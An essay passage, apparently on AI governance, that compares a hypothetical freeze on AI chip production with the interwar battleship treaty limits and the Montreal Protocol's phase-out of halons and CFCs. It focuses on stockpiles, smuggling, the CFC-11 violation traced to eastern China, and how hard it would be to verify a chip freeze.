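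The long pause did slow rearmament. Britain started building the battleship *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired, but the ship didn't enter service until December 1940. By the late 1930s, British factories could no longer make enough armour, so the navy ordered some from Czechoslovakia. Closing HBM and packaging lines for 15 years could weaken the chip industry in a similar way. But fabs that kept making phone processors throughout a freeze would retain most of the skills they needed.

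The treaty also had no inspectors. Governments could manage without them because battleships take years to build in large shipyards and are hard to hide afterwards. Some countries still lied about the size of their ships, which was harder to judge than the number. The number of AI chips a country has is also hard to judge.

The agreement ended because Japan rejected its permanent place below Britain and the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. Less than a year after the limits expired, its shipyards started building *Yamato*, a battleship about twice the treaty's size limit.

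### Halons, CFCs and a violation in the air

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each ozone-damaging chemical a country may produce and import, but it doesn't require owners to give up what they already have. Developed countries ended production of halons, which put out fires, at the start of 1994. They ended production of CFCs, used in refrigerators and insulating foam, at the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 to end production of both. Small exemptions covered uses without a good substitute.

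Stores of halon have lasted for decades. Halon 1301 protects aircraft engines, military vehicles and computer rooms from fire, and it stays in its cylinder unless there is a fire, a leak or a servicing mistake. A few per cent of the total escapes each year, similar to the annual failure rate of AI chips. As owners of computer rooms switched to other fire extinguishers, recycling companies cleaned the discarded halon and sold it to airlines and armed forces. The Montreal Protocol's technical committee on halons estimated in 2018 that supplies for civil aviation could run out between the early 2030s and the mid-2050s, roughly 40 to 60 years after developed countries stopped production.

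Most users of halon and CFCs had an alternative. The owner of a computer room could buy a different extinguisher, which freed the old one's halon for aircraft. Under a chip freeze, the natural substitute for an old AI chip would be a new one, which nobody could make. Most chip owners would therefore, like the airlines, have a strong reason to keep their old equipment working.

A long-lasting stock of halon was much easier to tolerate under the Montreal Protocol than a long-lasting stock of chips would be under a chip freeze. Halon damages the ozone layer only after it escapes, so a cylinder that stays sealed for 40 years does no damage during that time. If the danger comes from what AI systems can do, a chip contributes to it for as long as it keeps running.

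In the mid-1990s, American drivers still needed CFC-12 for the air conditioning in their older cars, so traders smuggled in thousands of tonnes of it, some from countries that could still legally produce it. A chip freeze that began earlier in some countries than in others would create the same opportunity to smuggle chips, which are worth far more per kilogram than CFCs.

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas's atmospheric concentration had fallen only half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South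 Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had also found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

Scientists could find this violation because CFC-11 mixes throughout the atmosphere and survives there for about 50 years, so monitoring stations far from any factory can measure it without a government's permission. Scientists also knew how quickly the concentration should fall if production had really stopped. The increase was still not published until several years after it began, partly because old foam and refrigerators were legally releasing CFC-11, and researchers had to show that the extra gas was unlikely to come from them.

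Inspectors of a chip freeze could draw a similar curve for the expected decline in computing power, but they could not independently measure the actual total. They would depend on each party's declarations, which would leave out any chips made secretly. Heat and electricity use might reveal a large data centre running those chips, but not how old the chips were. To discover new production, inspectors would need a recently made chip, a discrepancy in a supplier's records or an informant.
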